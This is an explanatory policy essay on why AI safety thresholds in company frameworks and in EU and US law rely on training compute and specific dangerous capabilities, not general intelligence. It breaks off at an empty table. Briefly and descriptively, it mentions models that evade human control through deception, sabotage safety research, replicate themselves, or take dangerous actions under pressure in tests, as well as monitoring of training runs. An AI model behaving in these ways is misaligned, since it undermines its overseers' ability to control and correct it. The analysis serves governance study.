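# Why frontier AI safety thresholds use specific dangerous capabilities and training compute, not general intelligence

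## What a safety threshold is and what it can be tied to

In the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), a safety threshold is a level set in advance at which a model's developer takes on additional safety duties, such as notifying a government, testing the model for dangerous abilities, protecting it against theft, or delaying its release until certain safeguards work. Thresholds appear in laws and in safety frameworks, which are policies AI companies publish that state which safeguards each model capability requires. They mostly apply to frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time.

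Lawmakers and companies have tied most of these thresholds either to training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, or to a named dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Very few thresholds refer to general intelligence, the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. General intelligence has no universally accepted definition.

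### The parts of a threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025) defines a threshold as a quantity, a value to compare it with, and a consequence that depends on the comparison. In American banking law, for example, a bank with $250 billion or more in total consolidated assets counts as "systemically important" under the Dodd-Frank Act, and the Federal Reserve watches it more closely. The report's AI example compares the compute used to train a model with 10^26 operations and puts models above that figure under more scrutiny.

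People can dispute each part separately. They might object to the value because they think 10^26 is too high, or to the quantity because they think regulators should look at biology skills instead of compute. Leaving general intelligence out of the rules is a choice about the quantity, but it also depends on the consequence, because a crude measurement does less harm when it only triggers a letter to a regulator.

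Some quantities are tied much more directly to harm than others. US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and the lead itself is what poisons children. A bank's assets do no harm in themselves, but regulators count them because bigger banks tend to do more damage when they fail. Assets are a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for something that matters but is hard to measure.

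AI has no equivalent of lead, a hazard that can be measured directly. Bommasani and colleagues describe thresholds for frontier AI as "pragmatic compromises" between the property that should, in theory, trigger scrutiny and what can be measured in practice. They add that most risks vary continuously while a threshold is a sharp line, so a model just under it is hardly safer than one just over it.

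### From computation to harm

Rule-makers can tie a safety threshold to any of the steps between training a model and the harm it might do. A developer first trains the model by running a large amount of data through a very large computation. The resulting model has some level of general capability, meaning its overall performance across many kinds of task. That performance is made up of specific abilities, most of them harmless or useful and a few of them dangerous. Harm follows only if somebody misuses a dangerous ability, or the model itself acts badly, and nothing stops it.

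Compute is an input to training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Their example is Nvidia's A100, rated at 312 trillion operations per second. Over a week it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, a thousand A100s would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in European law. Data is also an input, but more training data generally means more operations, so a compute figure already reflects it. Outsiders may also be unable to see how much data a developer used, as Bommasani and colleagues point out.

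Compute, the count of operations, matters because of what researchers call scaling laws. As compute grows, a model's loss (roughly, how wrong its predictions are) falls fairly predictably. Heim and Koessler reason that more compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with greater risk. These relationships are imprecise. On some tasks, larger models did worse for a while before they did better, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly even while loss declines smoothly. How much risk a model's capabilities create also depends heavily on factors outside the model, including how many people want to misuse it and how well a society can defend itself. Compute is therefore, in Heim and Koessler's words, a "very crude proxy" for risk.

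A threshold could also be tied to a general-capability index, a single number that summarises a model's scores on many different tests. Such an index reflects what the model can do and not merely what went into it. But it doesn't show which things the model can do, so two models could have the same score even if one was much better at virology. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, contains a threshold of roughly this kind, but with a list of scores instead of a single number. Developers who adopt it stay under light rules only while their models score below set levels on ordinary tests of question answering, mathematics and programming, and on some low-cost tests in dangerous fields.

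Dangerous-capability thresholds are even closer to harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Many such thresholds are based on uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task, or a harmless task that resembles it, with a model than with other available resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an uplift study as a comparison between people who have access to an AI system and a relevant baseline, such as people with only the internet. A chatbot may give detailed information about biology and still provide no uplift if any library holds the same information. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore focuses on whether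 a model meaningfully increases the harm its users can do, rather than on whether it ever produces dangerous content.

How much uplift a model provides depends on the baseline. If "other available resources" include last year's AI models, each new model may add only a little and pass, while the total danger climbs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep". Fixing the baseline at, say, the tools of 2023 prevents it, but then a careful developer has to account for dangers that less careful competitors have already spread. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

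A threshold tied to harm itself, at the far end of the chain, specifies a probability and a severity. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For a nuclear plant, British regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, regard such limits as the ideal in theory. They let a company measure the risks from cyberattacks and pathogens in the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, and see whether it is tolerating far more of one risk than the other, which a set of capability thresholds can hide.

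AI risk is hard to estimate because developers have very little record of past failures to count, while aviation regulators have a long one. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend deciding how much risk is acceptable, using that decision to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They would give risk estimates more weight if the estimates improved.

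One property, propensity, is not on this line. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes propensity, which is what a model tends to do, from what it is able to do. Two models may be equally able to break into a computer network, but only one of them may try it when an ordinary task gets difficult. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests that offers models dangerous tools and puts them under pressure, found general capability "largely decoupled" from safety propensity. If that result holds widely, a threshold on general intelligence would miss propensity just as a compute threshold does. Current practice treats propensity as optional. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), requires companies to define risk tiers by capabilities and allows them to add propensities.

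### Filters and tests

A filter identifies which models must be examined, and a test then determines what safeguards a particular model needs. The US Environmental Protection Agency takes this approach to pollution. It first checks whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration, and carries out a fuller assessment of the ecological risk only if it does.

Heim and Koessler base their case for compute on this distinction. They argue that a crude proxy should trigger only light, provisional duties, while a burdensome or final duty needs a measurement that tracks risk more closely. Compute suits the initial filter because developers can calculate it easily and estimate it before training starts, since they plan training runs that cost millions of dollars. Companies that rent out computing power can check it without seeing the model's design or training data. Compute is also hard to game, because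 a developer who cuts it while using the same methods generally gets a worse model, whereas a developer might lower a particular benchmark score without giving up much capability. Capability evaluations need a model to test, so they come later and assess risk more precisely.

Most current regimes have roughly this form, although the two parts are often in different documents. Laws use compute to identify which developers must evaluate and report. Company frameworks use dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards are needed. In December 2025, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it examined. Crossing a capability threshold does not by itself forbid release. The Frontier Model Forum describes a further judgement, made after the developer has added safeguards, about whether the model is safe enough to deploy or train further.

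A filter that catches a harmless model leads to an unnecessary examination, but when a filter misses a dangerous model, no test follows and possibly nobody notices. That argues for setting the filter low, though a low filter catches many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that the number of models above any fixed compute threshold will rise every year, and by more each year, which could strain the agencies that have to deal with them. A low threshold also doesn't help with capability gained after training, when a developer lets a model compute for longer before it answers or connects it to software tools. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, concludes from such cases that compute thresholds are still a useful pre-screen but are not sufficient on their own.

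### Developers, costs, models and impacts

Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds differently, by what the measured quantity describes. The quantity can describe the developer (how many employees it has), the cost of the model, the model's own properties (for instance, how well it finds software vulnerabilities), or the model's impact (how many people use it). They class training compute as a cost, alongside money. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which set a threshold of $100 million in training cost, but Newsom vetoed it.

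They advise legislatures to base a threshold on the purpose of the rule. A legislature that wants to spare start-ups should use staff or revenue. If it fears the misuse of a particular skill, it should test for that skill, and if it fears society's dependence on a few systems, it should count users. By that standard, compute is not a first choice for any legislature, because none objects to computation itself.

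Rules use compute for practical reasons. Bommasani and colleagues ask when a quantity becomes known, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether an outsider can check it. Outside checks matter because a rule can fail when companies alone decide whether it covers them, which Bommasani and colleagues say happened with an earlier AI policy in New York. User numbers are known only after release, and the developer of a freely downloadable model may never learn them. Headcount is easy to establish but picks out the wrong companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could look small by that measure, while a huge firm in another industry that was only experimenting with AI would fall under the rule.

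Even so, they endorse compute only weakly, writing that if policymakers use it at all, it may work best as an initial filter, and never alone. Heim and Koessler had called it the best tool currently available for initial filtering. The two pairs of lead authors differ mostly in tone, because both want something more precise to follow the filter.

General intelligence would be a model-level quantity, and it does poorly on the practical questions. Developers could measure it only once a model existed. Experts also disagree about how to define or measure even its best-known benchmark, artificial general intelligence, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Tests of dangerous capabilities also require an existing model, so any good reason to prefer them must be that there is more agreement about what to measure or that the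 measurement tracks harm more closely.

### A question of degree

A compute threshold applies regardless of a model's skill in biology or hacking. Its defenders value it because compute tracks general capability; *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explicitly describes compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities and its potential to cause harm. A law whose duties begin at 10^25 FLOP therefore already ties them indirectly to general capability. Present rules and a rule about general intelligence would differ partly in how directly they measure general capability, and at which stage. The change could be small at the filter stage, where scores on ordinary benchmarks in METR's template largely fill the role that compute fills in the laws.

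Under the same template, different dangerous capabilities require different protections. A model that can help people make chemical or biological weapons needs refusals or filters strong enough to deny malicious users any meaningful uplift. A model that can automate AI research needs protection against theft by state hackers, and before using the model, even internally, the developer must argue in writing that it will not do things like sabotage safety research. A single score for general intelligence might be a reason to look at a model more closely, but the developer could not use it to decide which of these protections to build.

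## What company safety frameworks say and the reasons they give

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all build general-purpose models, but each company's safety framework ties safeguards to a short list of dangers, and none sets a threshold at general intelligence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) begins with the company's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It doesn't discuss whether to set a threshold there, so readers have to infer most of OpenAI's reasons from its rules for choosing dangers.

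### The four policies

The companies revise these documents often. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, the latest being version 3.3 of May 26, 2026. The company completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, dated April 17. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the second version of a policy formerly called the Frontier AI Framework.

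OpenAI has used version 2 of its framework since April 2025 and plans to revise it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised an approach that goes beyond the current text. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the rewrite to models that were approaching or reaching the framework's highest thresholds. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got that far. The 2025 thresholds still applied on September 1, 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model at the top level for cybersecurity.

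| Policy | Named dangers | One threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.3 | Chemical and biological weapons and AI research, among others | AI that can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" (wording from version 3.0, which Anthropic later clarified) |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | The model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat |
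| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; misalignment and AI research | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at a severe scale (wording from version 3.0) |
| Meta, version 2 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control | Deployment "could substantially contribute to any threat scenario associated with a catastrophic outcome" |

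A typical threshold on misuse specifies who gets help, what they get help with, and which existing tools to compare the model with. OpenAI has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing kind of danger, and the company must have adequate safeguards working before release. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented kind of danger, and the safeguards must be in place even during development. Meta's wording is broad, but it refers to specific scenarios. In one of them, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software much faster or more cheaply than a team of human experts, who would need a month or more to find them.

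OpenAI's main stated reason for being this specific is that it believes only "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm. It takes particular care with those so that people can safely have the benefits of the rest. It also says, in its list of changes, that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability. A threshold on general intelligence would be of little use to a company that believes this, because it would apply to progress in medicine and mathematics as much as to progress in weapons design.

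The other companies' explanations focus more on proportionality. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. Anthropic wanted its original policy to be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". In May 2026, it changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons so that the threshold would more closely match the scenario the company feared.

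### What OpenAI's five criteria leave out

OpenAI sets thresholds for an ability and regularly tests for it only if the danger it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable".

OpenAI counts a danger as plausible only if it can identify a causal pathway from the ability to the harm, so a general worry that something will go wrong once models are clever enough doesn't qualify. Version 1 of its framework had a category for model autonomy, which included a model's ability to survive, copy itself and acquire resources without human help. OpenAI stopped tracking that ability in version 2 because it didn't have a mature enough account of how the ability would lead to harm.

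Under OpenAI's framework, the potential for severe harm is not enough for a threshold. The measurability criterion also requires tests that closely track that potential. OpenAI dropped nuclear weapons from its main list largely for this reason. Much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study the danger outside a classified setting. It also cited physical obstacles, such as obtaining fissile material.

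OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A fraud that ruined a few hundred families would fall far below this threshold, as would a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to a handful of users. OpenAI deals with these smaller harms through its other policies.

A danger is net new if nobody could cause the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools and without frontier AI. This excludes crimes that AI doesn't make easier. OpenAI suggests the tools of 2021 as the comparison, and a fixed date prevents the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about. OpenAI may still lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the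 change, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) described this as a willingness to consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one.

The last criterion, "instantaneous or irremediable", requires harm that people feel immediately or that cannot feasibly be remedied. It excludes slow damage that a society could still correct, such as a gradual loss of trust in news or a growing dependence on a few AI systems. Meta has an almost identical criterion, but acknowledges that some catastrophic harms "may unfold gradually or be partially remediable" and says that other company processes deal with them.

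OpenAI puts some of the excluded dangers into Research Categories, where it promises to define the threat and develop better tests. A few of these categories already carry requirements. For example, if a model can carry out a long harmful operation without human direction and is also at a High or Critical level in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against the model acting on its own.

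General intelligence could easily pass on severity but would probably fail on plausibility and measurability. It leads to harm by too many routes for anyone to identify a specific one, and a test of overall ability would only loosely track the potential for any particular harm. The criteria were therefore likely to produce a list of specific abilities, regardless of which dangers were greatest.

### Working backwards from harm

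Meta starts with the catastrophes it wants to prevent. It identifies scenarios that could lead to each one and the abilities a model would need to contribute, then designs tests. It argues that catastrophic outcomes change less than model abilities, so a policy based on outcomes should last longer. Its four criteria are nearly the same as OpenAI's, and OpenAI credits an earlier Meta framework as an influence. Meta has no separate criterion for measurability, but it counts a danger as plausible only if testers can simulate a scenario for it, which has much the same effect.

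One outcome in Meta's framework is the spread of known, medium-impact biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In the matching scenario, a small group gains enough scientific ability to carry out complex laboratory work. The model abilities that would help the group include graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry and skill at explaining technical material to non-experts. Any good science tutor has these abilities, so Meta's threshold is specific mainly because of the scenario.

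Meta applies a looser standard to loss of control than to weapons, where it names the harm first. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system, and cannot feasibly regain that ability. Because Meta doesn't think it can foresee all the harms that would follow, it lists failures of control instead: losing the ability to evaluate a system's safety before deployment, and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. It then assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually result.

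Google DeepMind also works backwards from the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm. For each one, it identifies the minimal set of abilities a model would need and uses that to define a Critical Capability Level. A model without those abilities shouldn't be able to cause harm that way, so the company can reserve its strictest measures for models that have them. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes that change but criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement, with little external accountability.

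Neither company can work back from a path to harm that nobody has thought of. Meta concedes in a footnote that it can't claim to have anticipated every scenario. Its definition of the Critical level partly addresses this, since it mentions novel catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity the company cannot bound with current methods. But the same sentence refers to a model enabling a threat scenario, so it's unclear whether a danger that fits none of the scenarios would count.

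### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

In version 1 of its framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the Critical threshold for persuasion, which was content persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025.

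OpenAI gave two reasons for leaving persuasion risks out of its framework. It wrote that many of the challenges need solutions at a "systemic or societal level", and that these risks did not meet the framework's criteria, which cover only severe harm as OpenAI defines it. The company said it would instead rely on measures such as investigating influence operations and banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying. It also said it supports technical standards and state laws that help people tell where content came from.

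The appeal to society is weak because OpenAI's entry for Critical biological capability also calls for society to respond, with better public policy and pandemic preparedness, and the company kept that threshold. thezvi similarly objects that the need for a societal response doesn't excuse OpenAI from having its own.

OpenAI's point about the criteria is better, though the company never says which criterion persuasion fails. Its wording suggests severity. A somewhat more convincing political message won't kill thousands of people. Ordinary persuasion probably fails the last criterion too, because its effects are likely to be slow and correctable. But a model at the old Critical level, able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest, could presumably talk a laboratory worker into handing over a pathogen. That harm would be severe and new, and possibly quick. OpenAI could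 have dropped the lower levels of persuasion and kept this one, or at least made it a Research Category.

Version 2 still covers some persuasion under other headings. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. Meta, which uses nearly the same criteria, covers a kind of persuasion as a financial crime. Its cybersecurity section includes mass fraud, including scams in which the criminal spends a long time winning a victim's trust before taking their savings.

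Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, five months after OpenAI's change, when it introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation. The threshold covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI has since returned to the subject in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which has a section on harmful manipulation. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. These differences suggest that the selection criteria leave a lot to the judgement of whoever applies them.

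### General measures as a reason to test

Company policies do use general measures of capability, mostly to decide whether a model needs the more specific tests. Before its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy required a new full assessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last fully assessed model, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute is the number of training operations, adjusted for improvements in training methods. For example, a model trained with twice as many operations, by a method that gets twice as much out of each one, would have four times the effective compute.

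Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold margin in effective compute between the point where its tests gave a warning and the point where a model became dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it hadn't designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict the margin with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic could use effective compute to schedule the next round of tests, but not to work out how far a model was from a particular dangerous ability.

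Two of the other policies that METR has compared rely on ordinary benchmarks. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, set a threshold of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. If a model beat that score, Magic would set up a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards before developing the model much further or releasing it. The problems aren't dangerous in themselves, but Magic used the score to judge whether its models were good enough, compared with those already available, that they might exceed all of them in dangerous abilities.

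Microsoft's early tests, which it calls leading indicators, cover areas including general reasoning, science and mathematics, planning, tool use and advanced software engineering. A model that does well enough to count as frontier then gets a deeper assessment for weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. The big companies lack a threshold for general capability itself. The closest example is the low-score rule in METR's template, which METR calls a "General Capability Threshold".

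The four large developers use overall ability in similar ways. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, any agent that substantially advances the capability frontier, and smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains. Meta typically examines a model for cybersecurity risks once it can code to a certain standard. It also publishes a new risk report when it releases a significant update that used substantially more compute than the last version it reported on. Meta says its first round of risk evaluations is meant to "validate the absence of risk". If a model does badly on simple hacking puzzles, for instance, Meta concludes that the model isn't a high cybersecurity risk and doesn't run the harder tests.

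A low score on Magic's programming test is fairly reassuring, because a model that can barely write a working program is unlikely to run a sophisticated cyberattack. A high score is much less informative, because a model could be excellent at programming and know little about growing viruses. Even a low score is reassuring only if the model's dangerous skills are not much stronger than its ordinary ones. A model trained mostly on biology could score poorly on the test and still be dangerous.

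OpenAI has gone further and attached safeguards to what looks like overall capability. Since August 2026, it has required automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models "of Sol capability or higher". Sol is another OpenAI model. OpenAI doesn't define Sol capability, but the rule isn't tied to a particular danger. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computation it covers. A stricter rule for Astra extends monitoring to all of its use with tools. That rule is tied to a specific danger, because OpenAI adopted it after finding that Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

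The August statement explains that the risks of developing and testing models inside the company grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI's September proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, follows the same reasoning. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, regardless of how much the model knows about biology or hacking. OpenAI's November 30 essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, written by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman with the company, argues for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". That would limit general ability, but the framework contains nothing like it.

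### Thresholds for AI research

All four companies also name AI research automation as a danger, and here the wording comes close to general ability. OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical level requires either an agent that surpasses human research scientists or much faster progress. For thePACE definition, the company would have to produce a new generation of model, comparable to the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, perhaps four weeks, and keep up that pace for several months.

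The other companies use similar language. In March 2025 Anthropic separated the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research from the ability to dramatically accelerate AI development. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has one level for a model that has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and another for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. Meta describes the relevant ability as consistently completing tasks that represent a researcher's work, without help.

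AI researchers read papers, write code, design experiments, work out why experiments fail and decide what to try next. A model that could replace them would need most of what people mean by general intelligence, including the ability to deal with problems nobody has solved before. It might still be very bad at law or at running a shop, so being able to replace AI researchers isn't the same as having general intelligence. But a threshold on general intelligence, if one could be written, would probably cover many of the same models as a threshold on replacing AI researchers.

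Anthropic's threshold depends on a measurement of general capability. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that compressing two years of progress into one means doubling the rate of progress "in aggregate AI capabilities". The phrase could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity. Applying the clarified rule requires adding up AI capabilities across many tasks and tracking the total over time, which is the purpose of a general-capability index.

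Earlier versions of the policy measured progress by effective compute. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of leading models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Fitting two years of that growth into one would mean a 1,225-fold increase (35 × 35), which the company rounded to a thousandfold. Both this measure and the current one track how fast AI is improving. A threshold on general intelligence would instead track how capable a particular model is, and even a brilliant model wouldn't speed up AI progress if nobody used it for research.

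The reasons for these thresholds are also more general than the reasons for the others. OpenAI worries that new abilities and risks could emerge too quickly for its oversight to identify and reduce them, and Meta describes the same scenario, with new capabilities and behaviours appearing faster than the organisation can evaluate them. A threshold on AI research lets the companies prepare for dangers they can't yet name, which is what people who favour a general-intelligence threshold want that threshold to do.

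Self-improvement fits awkwardly with OpenAI's own criteria. OpenAI calls it a plausible, net new and potentially irremediable risk, yet describes the eventual harm only as "hard-to-predict". The company moved autonomous replication to a Research Category because the path to harm was too unclear, but the path from faster research to thousands of deaths is not much clearer. OpenAI treats the High level for self-improvement as an early milestone, by which it should have made significant progress on safety research and security, and doesn't tie that level to any severe harm. This is a sensible precaution, but it shows that OpenAI will relax its criteria for a general danger that it considers important enough.

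### Stated reasons and motives

All of these explanations come from companies that sell AI models. A short list of named dangers lets a company keep improving and selling its products until tests suggest that one of those dangers is near, whereas a threshold on general intelligence could affect every major release. The safety argument and the commercial interest therefore favour the same choice, and readers can't tell from the published text how much each counted. OpenAI's motive for removing persuasion is also unclear. It could have written the same paragraph whether it sincerely thought persuasion fell below its standard for severe harm or simply wanted fewer obligations. Internal records might settle such questions, as might a company's behaviour when following its own rule would cost it money.

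Whether a company's reasons are good doesn't depend on its motives for giving them. OpenAI's belief that only a limited number of capabilities can pose new severe risks is a factual claim, so it could be correct even if the company adopted it for convenience. A severe harm from a capability that nobody had listed would be evidence against the claim, even if OpenAI made it sincerely.

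## What laws say and the reasons lawmakers give

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to a threshold on general capability than any of the big companies' frameworks or any American law. It covers "general-purpose AI models", which Article 3 defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Every provider of such a model has a few basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties, including testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Act treats a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities".

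### Europe's general standard

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition doesn't mention biology or hacking.

This makes the standard relative, which is odd for a safety rule. Suppose a model was among the best in 2024, and by 2026 a dozen others were far better. Under a literal reading, the older model would no longer have high-impact capabilities, even if it could still help someone make a pathogen. The definition is also hard to apply because it doesn't specify how to combine capabilities. A developer whose model ranked first at mathematics and tenth at translation couldn't easily tell whether it matched the most advanced models.

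Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Act's recitals, which give the legislators' reasons, describe training compute as one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities. The Commission may change the threshold as training methods and hardware improve.

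The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. Annex XIII lists what it should consider: the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, the number of users, and the results of benchmarks and other evaluations. When considering evaluations, officials may look at how many tasks a model can do without further training, how well it learns new and distinct tasks, and how autonomously it works. These criteria describe general intelligence fairly well, and are probably the closest any law in force comes to measuring it. But the annex sets no passing score and assigns no weights, so although it can guide an official's judgement about one model, developers can't use it to work out whether their own model would be designated.

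The Commission judges even "significant generality" partly by training compute. In guidelines published in July 2025, it said it would generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it could generate language, or images or video from text. It makes an exception for models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech.

For models above the higher threshold, the EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The EU therefore uses general capability, mostly estimated from compute, to decide which companies must look for dangers, and a list of specific risks to decide what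 they must look for first. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the European regime covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law.

### The American line at 10^26

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousandth as much, presumably because a specialised biology model could be dangerous at a size that would be trivial for a chatbot. Governments have rarely adjusted a compute threshold to suit a particular danger in this way.

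The order called its target a "dual-use foundation model". To qualify, a model had to be broadly applicable and also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts with weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. The compute figures were meant to apply only until the Commerce Department worked out something better, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before that happened. State bills that CSIS describes as inspired by the order kept the higher figure.

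California's SB 1047 added a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations to its $100 million threshold for training cost. Under the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a developer had to be able to shut a model down completely and have a written safety protocol before starting training, so the threshold had to be something the developer could know in advance. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee judged the amended version a strong response to the possibility that people might lose control of AI systems that act on their own, and that humanity might not survive. Its amendments would have let a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027.

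Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that by focusing on the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, and applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large model performed them. These objections to compute thresholds don't support using general intelligence instead, because a general-intelligence threshold would also miss small, specialised models.

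A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" (quoted in MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*, 2025). He had objected to the same threshold in SB 1047, but SB 53 mainly changed the consequences of crossing it. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, and CSIS found none in the newer bills it examined from Illinois, Michigan and New York. Developers over the threshold must publish information about their models and report serious incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this as a choice of transparency and disclosure over "control or capability restrictions". Newsom could reasonably have thought 10^26 too crude for the duties in SB 1047 but acceptable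 for these.

SB 53 also addresses dangerous capabilities. It sets a compute threshold itself but leaves each company to set its own capability thresholds. In 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee amended the bill to require developers to include capability thresholds in their safety protocols. The enacted law requires large developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

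California defined a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both of the state's bills, gave his reasons in a press release on a California State Senate website. He quoted the governor's working group, which had found growing evidence that models add to weapons risks from novices and to concerns about loss of control.

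New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, and Illinois's SB 315 are closely related. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three enacted laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois goes furthest by requiring outside audits of large developers.

| Law | Filter | Named risks |
|---|---|---|
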